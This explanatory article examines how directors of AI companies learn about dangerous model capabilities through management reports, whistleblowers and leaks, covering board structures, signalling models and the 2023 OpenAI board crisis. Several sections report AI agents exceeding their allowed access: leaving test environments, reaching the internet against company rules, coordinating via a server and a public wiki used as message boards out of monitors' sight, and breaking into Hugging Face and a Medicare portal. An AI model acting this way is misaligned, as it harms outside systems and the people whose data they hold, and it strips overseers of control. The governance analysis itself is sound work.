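# How whistleblowers and leaks inform AI company directors about dangerous capabilities

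## Directors, whistleblowers and leaks at AI companies

A company's board of directors appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, the board also judges whether a model is too dangerous to release or keep using. Directors rarely test a model themselves. Many have full-time jobs elsewhere, and most of what they know about a model comes from the executives they supervise. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows more than the other.

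Directors also sometimes learn of a danger when an employee writes to the board, a departing executive explains why she is leaving, or a newspaper publishes an internal document. These routes matter most for dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make biological weapons, because often only the few people who ran a test know what the model did in it.

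### What a board can demand, and what it usually gets

Anthropic and OpenAI both operate under Delaware corporate law, under which the board directs a company's affairs. Any single director may inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director, and can go to court if management refuses. Most other powers require a majority vote. With a majority, the board can question executives, instruct them to make staff available for interviews, hire its own lawyers or technical experts, and replace the chief executive, but it cannot compel a former employee to talk.

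OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later, while most of the directors who had voted him out left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). One of those directors, Helen Toner, later alleged that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She told a podcast, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If her account is right, it points to a weakness in the right to inspect records, because a director has to suspect that something exists before she can ask for it.

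Directors normally receive information about dangerous capabilities without having to demand it. Executives brief the board at its meetings, and if the board has a safety committee, its members get more detailed papers in advance. Those papers are based on evaluation reports. To evaluate a model's hacking ability, for instance, staff give it tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a server, and record how often it succeeds. The result depends on the tools the model has, the number of attempts and the time allowed, so two honest teams can reach different answers about the same model. Some companies also let third-party evaluators such as METR run their own tests. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the safety tests and their results.

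Management writes or commissions nearly all the information that directors receive about dangerous capabilities. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from experts chosen with reasonable care. A board that reads its papers and asks sensible questions therefore has little legal reason to look for more, although directors do have a duty to oversee the company's main risks.

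### Who oversees safety at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models. The Group is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time, although it held only 26% of the Group's equity after the October 2025 reorganisation.

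The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board that also oversees safety in the business. When the board set it up in May 2024, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, the company handed it to independent directors, meaning directors who are not executives and have no material tie to management. The committee also gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, Fortune (2024) reported.

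Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. According to the two organisations, both attend the Group's board as non-voting observers. Because of this overlap, a warning to one board will soon reach the other. Altman sits on both, so he will normally see whatever goes to the full board, and an employee with a complaint about him would do better to write to the committee or to one director.

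Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It has a seven-seat board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic created the trust because, it argued, public benefit status allows directors to consider the public's interests without making them accountable to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, a special share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold 50.1% of the vote on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

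It is unclear how firm the trust's majority is. The Tech Portal counts four of the seven seats for it. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says that the trust elects three directors and nominates a seventh, but that the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can seat or remove the seventh. It adds that the founders are likely to control that committee. This summary, which the site compiled partly by machine from a CTV News report, is a weak source, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, also places Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

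Vacant seats can also affect who controls a board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by loops (2026), one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, before the listing, which left three trust directors and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the power to break a tie. If the board had split evenly, he would have had the deciding vote even though the board supervises him.

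The trustees cannot stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the filing gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Trustees who heard of a dangerous model could advise the executives and, if the board did nothing, change the directors under the trust's control. The trustees may also have their own sources of information. Although their regular safety briefings come from the company, the trust can also ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to *The Filing*, a blog post on DEV Community that describes both arrangements.

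A trustee can also become a company executive. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). If an employee had confided in him as a trustee in July, he would have been an executive a month later.

Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no comparable board of its own. Its chief executive reports to Alphabet's chief executive. Alphabet's directors therefore have authority over its models, and they also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing. Alphabet has no counterpart to Anthropic's trust.

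The table lists the members of the bodies most involved in safety. The sources are OpenAI Foundation and Inside Philanthropy for OpenAI's current members, KSL for Anthropic's committee, and Kahn for Anthropic's trustees.

| Company | Body | Members | Where the chief executive sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Christiano; Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman were members in September 2024 | On both boards, but not on the committee |
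| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee of the board | Vas Narasimhan, Chris Liddell | On the board, which his sister Daniela Amodei chairs |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Chris Stubbs; one vacancy in October 2026 | Outside it; trustees are independent of management |
| Google DeepMind | None of its own; Alphabet's board | Alphabet's directors | Below Alphabet's chief executive |

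### The period before release

Companies publish a system card when they release a model, but by then staff may have been using the model for weeks or months. Training produces usable versions along the way, and staff test them, write code with them, and use them in research on the next model. During that time the public may have no document to read, and directors know what management has chosen to tell them.

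A capability can do harm in that period, because a model that can break into networks needs only a network connection to do so. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, September 2026) describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) entered outside computer systems without the knowledge of the company's researchers. In one of them, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out while taking part in an evaluation. Until then, management could not have told directors about OpenAI's part in the attack, because management did not know.

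Some of the heaviest uses of a model may never involve releasing it. In a statement that Raj reports, Christiano argued that AI systems could soon automate AI research entirely, and that the resulting acceleration could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade, though he called the evidence for this forecast uncertain. The companies are working towards something like it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a business plan built on models that help to build their successors. A committee's power to delay a launch does not help it oversee a model that the company keeps for internal use. Its power to supervise evaluations can help, but only if someone tells the committee that an evaluation took place.

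### Four routes for the same finding

An internal report is a concern that someone raises inside the company, such as with a manager, a hotline, a committee or the board. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company, so an internal report can also be whistleblowing. A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever the motive. An engineer who gives a journalist proof of a hidden danger has leaked, and so has one who sells product plans to a rival, but selling the plans is not whistleblowing.

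An invented example shows what difference the route makes. A company plans to release a model in May. In its official evaluation, which ended in February, the company gave the model a few attempts at each target and concluded that it could not break into a defended network. In March, a researcher at the company gives the model better tools and more time, and it gets into a copy of a corporate network in four runs out of ten. Her colleagues already use the model every day to write code.

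Suppose an employee tells her manager that a model showed a dangerous capability in her test. He sees the logs that afternoon and asks for a repeat under controlled conditions, which takes two weeks. He then passes the result to the head of safety, who takes it to the executive in charge of the release. The directors hear last, perhaps from a line in the committee's April papers, and they may hear nothing if someone along the way decides that her set-up was unrealistic. But the manager, the head of safety and the executive are the people best placed to spot a mistake in her test, and they can restrict the model inside the company the same day.

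If she writes directly to a director, he learns that evening what she found, in her own words, and the executives may not know for days. He may be unable to judge the claim and cannot halt a release alone, but he can ask for her logs and the February report and take them to colleagues who have the authority to act. What happens next depends largely on whom she contacts. At OpenAI, a member of the SSC sits on a body that can delay the launch. At Anthropic, a director can put the matter to the board, whereas a trustee can only give advice or, later, help change the directors. A researcher at Google DeepMind would have to find a way to reach someone on Alphabet's board.

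She could instead go to a regulator or a third-party evaluator. A regulator with the legal power to demand documents can compare her logs with the February report, but that takes time, and the directors may first hear of it when the regulator's questions reach the company's lawyers, possibly after May. An evaluator that already had access to the model could repeat her test much sooner. One without access would probably have to ask management for it, and the executives would then know before the board did.

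If the researcher goes to a journalist, the executives usually find out when the reporter asks them for comment. They may call the directors that night, or the directors may read the article when everyone else does. The public gets a less precise account than the researcher has, because the reporter can write that the model broke into a network but will struggle to check the figure of four in ten or how closely the copy resembled a real system. People who would like to misuse the model also read the article. Management can no longer keep the subject from the directors, but the directors have only a newspaper story and perhaps a company denial, and they still need to ask for the logs.

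An employee worried about a model's dangerous capabilities may well tell her manager in March, a director in April when nothing seems to have happened, and a journalist in May. By then her colleagues will have been using the model for at least two months.

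## Why executives know more than directors

In the invented example, the researcher's result may take weeks to reach the directors, or never reach them, even if nobody lies. A research team produces far more results than a board could read, so people at each level decide what to pass on, and any of them can leave out something a director would have wanted to know.

### How a finding shrinks on its way up

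Information is first lost when someone chooses what to report. Unlike the company's official evaluation in February, the researcher's test in March didn't follow a plan, so whoever writes the evaluation report can leave it out as unofficial. That is often reasonable, because staff try many things with a new model, most of which reveal little, and nobody could use a report that listed them all.

The information chosen for reporting gets shorter at each level. The researcher tells her manager which tools she gave the model and that it succeeded in four runs out of ten. He passes on the success rate but leaves out the details of the tools. The head of safety, who has a dozen risks to cover, writes of "partial success in an enhanced setting", and the directors' paper gives the model an amber rating for hacking. That rating may well be right, but a director can't tell from it that the model succeeded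 in four runs out of ten.

Checking the result also takes time. The committee meets every three months. If the repeat of her test ends the day after the April papers go out, the directors won't read about it until July, two months after the planned release, unless someone thinks it urgent enough to phone the chair.

Executives also choose how to describe the results to directors. The February and March results are both true, and an executive who thinks the official test is more realistic will lead with the February one in good faith. But he has an interest in thinking so, because a delay would cost money and might let a competitor get ahead.

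If the manager, the head of safety and the executive each pass on four out of five of the concerns they receive, only about half reach the directors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In practice, the losses are also unlikely to be random. People tend to hold back concerns that are uncertain or disruptive to the schedule, and early evidence of a dangerous capability is often both.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes a warning that reached OpenAI's top executives. Months before the company's agents attacked outside systems, two employees emailed their concerns about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The reporters saw messages from the exchange, but they have only the employees' word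 that no new security measures followed. An outside director would have known about the warning only if someone had told them.

Employees also told Frenkel and colleagues that Altman is not closely involved in security, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily decisions. If so, even the chief executive learns much of what he knows about security from other people.

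Warnings sometimes reach directors. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised concerns about the company's internal security practices even before it launched ChatGPT. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, a second-hand summary of what appears to be the same reporting, adds that they warned the board as well as management. If that is right, the directors at the time had the information, so filtering cannot explain their action or inaction.

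### Why a stricter board may hear less

A tougher board can make the problem worse by discouraging the chief executive from sharing what he knows. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him. He knows things that the directors do not, and he decides whether to tell them. If he does, they give him better advice, but they also monitor him more intensively, which he does not want.

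As an invented example, suppose good advice is worth 5 to the chief executive. He would lose 3 from closer control by a friendly board and 8 from closer control by an independent one, so he shares what he knows only with the friendly board. The independent board has less information, although it would have used it better. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can be the better choice.

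The argument assumes that the chief executive values the directors' advice, disagrees with them about at least some decisions, and can keep the information from them. It also assumes that the directors cannot promise to use what he tells them only for advice. "Better" means better for shareholders, so harm to anyone else does not count. A friendly board that hears about a dangerous capability and does little about it could be good by that standard but bad for the public.

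OpenAI took Altman off its Safety and Security Committee in 2024 and gave the committee the power to delay a launch. The logic of Adams and Ferreira's paper suggests that these changes, by making the committee a tougher monitor, gave management more reason to be careful about what it tells the members. The paper is theoretical, though, and does not show how any AI company's board behaves. Whether OpenAI's management has told the committee less is not public.

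Two features of AI companies could change the result. Few directors can give useful advice on whether a model can break into a network, so the chief executive gains little by consulting them and may tell even a friendly board little about it. Employees also know much of what the chief executive knows. A chief executive who expects one of them to write to the board gains less by staying silent, so the directors can be strict without losing as much information.

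### How much a biased executive can convey

Executives who do report to the board often report vaguely. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when two people's aims differ slightly, a vague message may be the most that one can credibly send the other. In their model, an informed sender (here, an executive) gives a message to a receiver (the board), who then takes an action that affects them both.

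Suppose the danger of an AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the executive knows this number. The board chooses a response from 0 (release as planned) to 1 (shut the AI model down), and wants the response to equal the danger. Its loss is the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.2 is four times as bad as a gap of 0.1. The executive's loss is calculated the same way, except that he wants a response 0.1 lower than the danger. The board knows his preference, and he faces no penalty for lying.

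The executive cannot credibly give an exact figure. If the danger is 0.6, he wants a response of 0.5, so he would say 0.5 to a board that believed him. A board that knows his bias would add 0.1 to whatever he said, so he would say 0.4 instead.

He can credibly choose between two vague messages, because understating the danger would then move the response a long way. Suppose he says only whether the danger is below or above a cut-off, *c*. The board's best response to "below" is the middle of that range, *c*/2, and its best response to "above" is (1 + *c*)/2. For him to report honestly on both sides of the cut-off, he must be indifferent between the two messages when the danger is exactly *c*. His preferred response at that point, *c* − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the board's two responses:

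*c* − 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = ¼ + *c*/2

The solution is *c* = 0.7. The board responds with 0.35 when the executive says "below 0.7" and with 0.85 when he says "above 0.7". If the danger is 0.75, he wants a response of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so he admits that the danger is above 0.7. If the danger is 0.65, he wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so he says "below 0.7". The board therefore can't tell a danger of 0.05 from one of 0.65, and its response of 0.35 is far too strict for the first and far too mild for the second.

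A third message would not work with this bias. By the same reasoning, each range must be shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three ranges with lengths *L*, *L* − 0.4 and *L* − 0.8 add up to 1 only if *L* is about 0.73, which would make the last length negative. For any bias *b*, the two-message cut-off is 0.5 + 2*b*. At a bias of 0.25, the cut-off reaches 1, so nothing lies above it and the executive can no longer convey anything.

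Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect beforehand to do best with the largest workable number of messages, and the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, though the theorem itself was correct.

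In this example, vagueness harms the board more than the executive's bias does. With two messages, the board's average loss is 0.031. If the board let him choose the response, it would always be 0.1 too low, but the loss would be only 0.01. A board may therefore have good reason to defer to an executive it believes is only slightly biased. But real directors do not know the size of the bias. If it were 0.3, the loss from deferring would be 0.09, which is greater than the loss from ignoring him.

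Now suppose that an employee also knows the danger and reports to the board separately. If she wants exactly what the board wants, she can state the figure and the board can believe her. She can help even if she is as biased as the executive but in the opposite direction, wanting a response 0.1 higher than the board does. If neither knows what the other has told the board, there is an equilibrium in which she says whether the danger is above 0.2 and he says whether it is above 0.8. The board then responds with 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. At a danger of 0.2 she would like 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, and at 0.8 he would like 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. Neither therefore gains by misreporting, and the board can now tell a danger of 0.05 from one of 0.65.

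| Who reports to the board | What the board can distinguish | Board's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | 0.083 |
| Executive who wants a response 0.1 lower | Below or above 0.7 | 0.031 |
| The same executive and an employee who wants a response 0.1 higher | Below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, above 0.8 | 0.019 |
| Employee who wants what the board wants | The exact danger | 0 |

Other equilibria exist with two informants, and some convey more information. But a second executive with the same bias as the first would not add a cut-off in this way, because the equations would again require a range of negative length. A director who dismisses a warning because its author opposes the release may therefore be discarding information that is useful partly because the author's bias differs from management's.

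In practice an executive who lies to directors may lose his job, and directors can check some of what he tells them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Under those rules, if directors know that an executive has a test result and he does not show it to them, they can assume that it is bad, so he does better to show them any result but the worst. This works only if they know that the test took place. In the invented example they have never heard of the March test, so they can infer nothing from its absence from their papers. If an employee told a director only that someone had run such a test, the director could ask for the result.

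### Evaluations are hard to read and soon out of date

Few directors of AI companies can read an evaluation of a dangerous capability as confidently as a bank's directors can usually read its accounts. OpenAI's safety committee includes two AI researchers, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, but neither member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee made his career in AI research.

Even a simple percentage can mislead. Suppose a model gets into a test network on one attempt in ten. If it makes ten independent attempts, it has about a 65% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Management could truthfully report that the model usually fails, based on one attempt, or that it usually succeeds, based on ten. A director who does not know to ask about the number of attempts will accept whichever version management chose.

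The facts can also change between board meetings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack on Hugging Face to training runs in May and June. On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had used the same server to reach the internet, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. If a board had met in early May and next in early August, all of this would have happened between its meetings.

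### What OpenAI's own executives did not know

Executives can only filter information that has reached them, and during OpenAI's incidents in 2026 it sometimes had not. The table draws on OpenAI's published accounts for the Hugging Face attack, and on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) for the entry into an Australian Medicare data portal.

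| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet against the company's rules | An internal team saw instances of it |
| 18 June | An agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking evaluation | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Another alert follows the failure of an internal server | The leaders of the incident response, who did not grasp how the agents were communicating |
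| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads investigators to the agents, and they connect them with the break-in | Investigators |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | The public also knows |
| By 12 August | The security team records the Medicare incident | The security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian agency that runs Medicare | The agency has the email but has not read it |

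The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, one team had seen the unauthorised internet access by late May, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI's technical report says that responders had traced the activity to agents using the server as a message board by 27 June. Eight days later, the leaders of the response still did not know about the message board or its significance. The information had not reached an executive who could have decided whether to tell the directors. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and said in August that it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

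In the Medicare case, it seems that nobody at OpenAI knew for almost eight weeks that an agent assigned to research medical spending had got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI discovered this after the Hugging Face attack, when it reviewed what Information Age reports were "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told the Australian government four weeks later, through an inbox for tips from the public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

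Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the four-week delay arose because staff saw the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Treating an incident as technical also makes it less likely to reach a board, since directors are not the staff's technical counterparts. The Australian government's cybersecurity staff also took about 36 hours to find OpenAI's email and several days to check the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

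Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet, and notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident. If these measures work as he described, executives should learn of the next incident sooner, but the measures alone do not ensure that anyone tells the directors.

### When the directors heard

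OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly when it first told its directors about either incident. The earliest dated sign that they knew of the Hugging Face attack is a spokesperson's statement, reported by Fortune (2026) on 24 July, that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI's page on the incident uses almost the same words. The committee was therefore involved within four days of OpenAI linking its agents to the attack. Nothing public shows whether its members had heard about the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, or whether management told them about the Medicare breach in August, in September or only when the Australian government announced it.

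In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress asked when and how OpenAI first learned of the attack. An answer would not establish when the information reached the board.

### What no insider could have reported

The two incidents also show that whistleblowing can help only once someone inside the company knows about a problem. On 18 June nobody at OpenAI appears to have known that an agent had entered the Medicare portal, so no employee could have reported it. Outsiders may notice first. In May, OpenAI's agents turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, into another message board. According to The Next Web, no automated monitoring caught them, and a group of researchers found more than 15,000 edits on the site and traced them to the agents. OpenAI officials learned of the episode weeks before it became public, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI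 acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, which cites earlier Reuters reporting, so an insider could have told a director during those weeks.

According to Frenkel and colleagues, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems without the companies knowing.

The internet access in late May was different, because a team at OpenAI had seen it. A member of that team could have written to the safety committee more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but would first have had to recognise the access as more than a fault in a test environment. OpenAI says that at the time of the July alert it still did not understand what the agents' behaviour implied.

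## What insiders told OpenAI's directors in 2023

The best-documented case of insiders informing an AI company's directors is at OpenAI, where it led to Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Much of the detail comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and OpenAI's former chief scientist, in a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) on 1 October 2025. More witnesses testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in May 2026. The rest comes from unsworn interviews and press reports.

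OpenAI's board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were executives. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded Quora; Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. The board once had nine members, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. Four votes were therefore enough to remove him.

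Before they voted, the directors had learned of five episodes in which they believed that Altman had kept something from them or misled someone.

| Episode | When it happened | How the directors found out | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund | The fund dates from 2021 | Not from Altman, according to Toner | Up to two years |
| Launch of ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | On Twitter, according to Toner | After the launch |
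| Safety approval of three GPT-4 features | Altman assured the board of it in December 2022 | Toner asked for the documents | Some time after the meeting |
| Test of GPT-4 in India | By December 2022 | An employee told McCauley | After the test had begun |
| Safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Sutskever's memo | Probably a few months at most |

### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

Toner first made her allegation about ChatGPT on a podcast. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, has since said under oath that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but Toner had made the same complaint two years before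 the trial.

Executives may simply have seen no need to tell the board about ChatGPT if nobody expected it to attract much attention. People inside OpenAI reportedly thought of it as a "low-key research preview", and developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. The directors would have more reason to complain if they regularly heard about small product changes than if they met rarely and mostly discussed money. Either way, they missed a decision to release a product built on an existing model.

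Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI launched to invest in young AI companies. The directors had assumed that the company owned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, puts the fund at $175 million. According to Fortune (2024), Toner alleges that Altman did not tell the board he owned the fund while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which also draws on Hagey, reports that one director said the fund was not sharing its returns with investors.

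In *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman answers that he did not benefit from the fund. According to thezvi, he has also said that the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. He gave up control in April 2024. Even if he made nothing from the fund, the directors had a reason to want to know about it, because they relied on his advice about when to release models, and a fund of this kind could own shares in companies that would gain from an early release.

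### One board meeting in December 2022

At a meeting in December 2022, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three somewhat controversial features of GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing to release. The DSB was a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel meant to review risky releases. It was not a board of directors and had no power over the chief executive.

Toner asked for the documents and found that the DSB had approved only one of the three features. The other two were reportedly fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, and a personal assistant version of the model. Toner could check Altman's statement because he had referred to a decision by a specific body, so she knew which documents to ask for.

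She could not have done the same for the test in India. Microsoft had let people there use GPT-4 through its search engine, Bing, before the DSB approved it. Altman briefed the directors for hours without mentioning this. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. In Hagey's March 2025 account in the Journal, as Windows Central relays it, an independent director likewise heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

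The directors learned of the test through a chance conversation. The employee did not use a hotline or write to a committee, and might well have assumed that McCauley already knew. It also helped that McCauley was in the building. Sutskever testified that she and Toner attended board meetings in person "from time to time", but he could not confirm that either always did.

The published accounts agree that Altman did not tell the board about the test, but they differ on his role in it. Thezvi writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch it. Windows Central and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* attribute the test to Microsoft and fault Altman only for not telling the board. Approving a partner's breach is more serious than failing to report it, but there is little public evidence that Altman approved this one.

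People also disagree about how much the test mattered. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the missed review "just was kind of completely ignored". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety policy at the company, did not think the model used in India posed any great risk. Thezvi disagrees, arguing that what came out of the test entered the training data of later models and so may have affected them permanently. But few people would have predicted those side effects in 2022, and they do not suggest that the model could do anything dangerous. The directors' complaint was that a required review had not happened and that their chief executive had not told them.

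Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, quoting an article in The Atlantic, notes that the board had already discovered a breach of the DSB's procedures, and other matters on which Altman had not been forthcoming, before Sutskever brought his own concerns to three of its members.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Some reports of the trial merge the India test with a later dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. In the India test, people used a different model before the DSB had approved it. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute concerns what Altman told another executive about a lawyer's advice.

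The executive was Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Altman told her that, according to the company's legal team, GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the DSB. Murati asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel, about this on Slack, and he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". In sworn video testimony shown at the trial, a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. She answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which cites The Verge.

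A representative of OpenAI has called the matter "not a big deal". Kwon's message is good evidence that he had not given the advice as Altman described it. It does not show whether Altman lied or misunderstood something Kwon or another lawyer had told him. Murati could testify only to what she believed.

The exchange also does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo missed a review. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB and that, in hindsight, he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review. Thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, considers the decision not to send this model to the DSB reasonable enough and objects only to the misstatement of the lawyer's opinion.

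The directors read about this episode in Sutskever's memo, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and got the information from Murati, who had got it from Kwon.

### How the memo reached three directors

Another senior researcher had contacted the board before Sutskever did. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety, emailed some directors that the company had "been going off the rails on its mission". He complained that it put products and revenue first and safety last. McCauley wrote to her fellow directors that they should examine the company more closely. Leike's email concerned the company's priorities, and a director could not check it the way Toner had checked the DSB's approvals.

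Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. As a director, he could have raised them at any board meeting during that time, but Altman and Brockman would have been present.

Sutskever eventually confided in Toner about what he saw as Altman's management problems. He testified that he had not dealt with her often in 2023 and had at one point supported removing her from the board or asking her to leave. In October of that year she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to write such an article.

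One of the most serious allegations against Altman also concerns the article. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board because of it, but McCauley had said no such thing. Toner also alleges that Altman lied to other directors to push her out. Unlike most of what insiders told the board, this claim was about a conversation with a director, so the directors could check it with one another. Altman attributes criticism of his honesty to having avoided conflict too much, especially early in his career.

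Sutskever then talked to all three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo by his recollection, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever testified that he got most or all of them from Murati. The material included Slack messages and personnel documents. Some of the images were phone photographs, apparently taken that way to leave no trace on company devices.

The resulting memo about Altman was 52 pages long. On the first page, Sutskever wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that he undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever testified that he wanted the directors to know this and thought the appropriate action was "termination". He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman. Reporters who have reviewed the memos describe about seventy pages of messages and documents. Some of the claims in the memos were second-hand,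 and Sutskever had not verified them.

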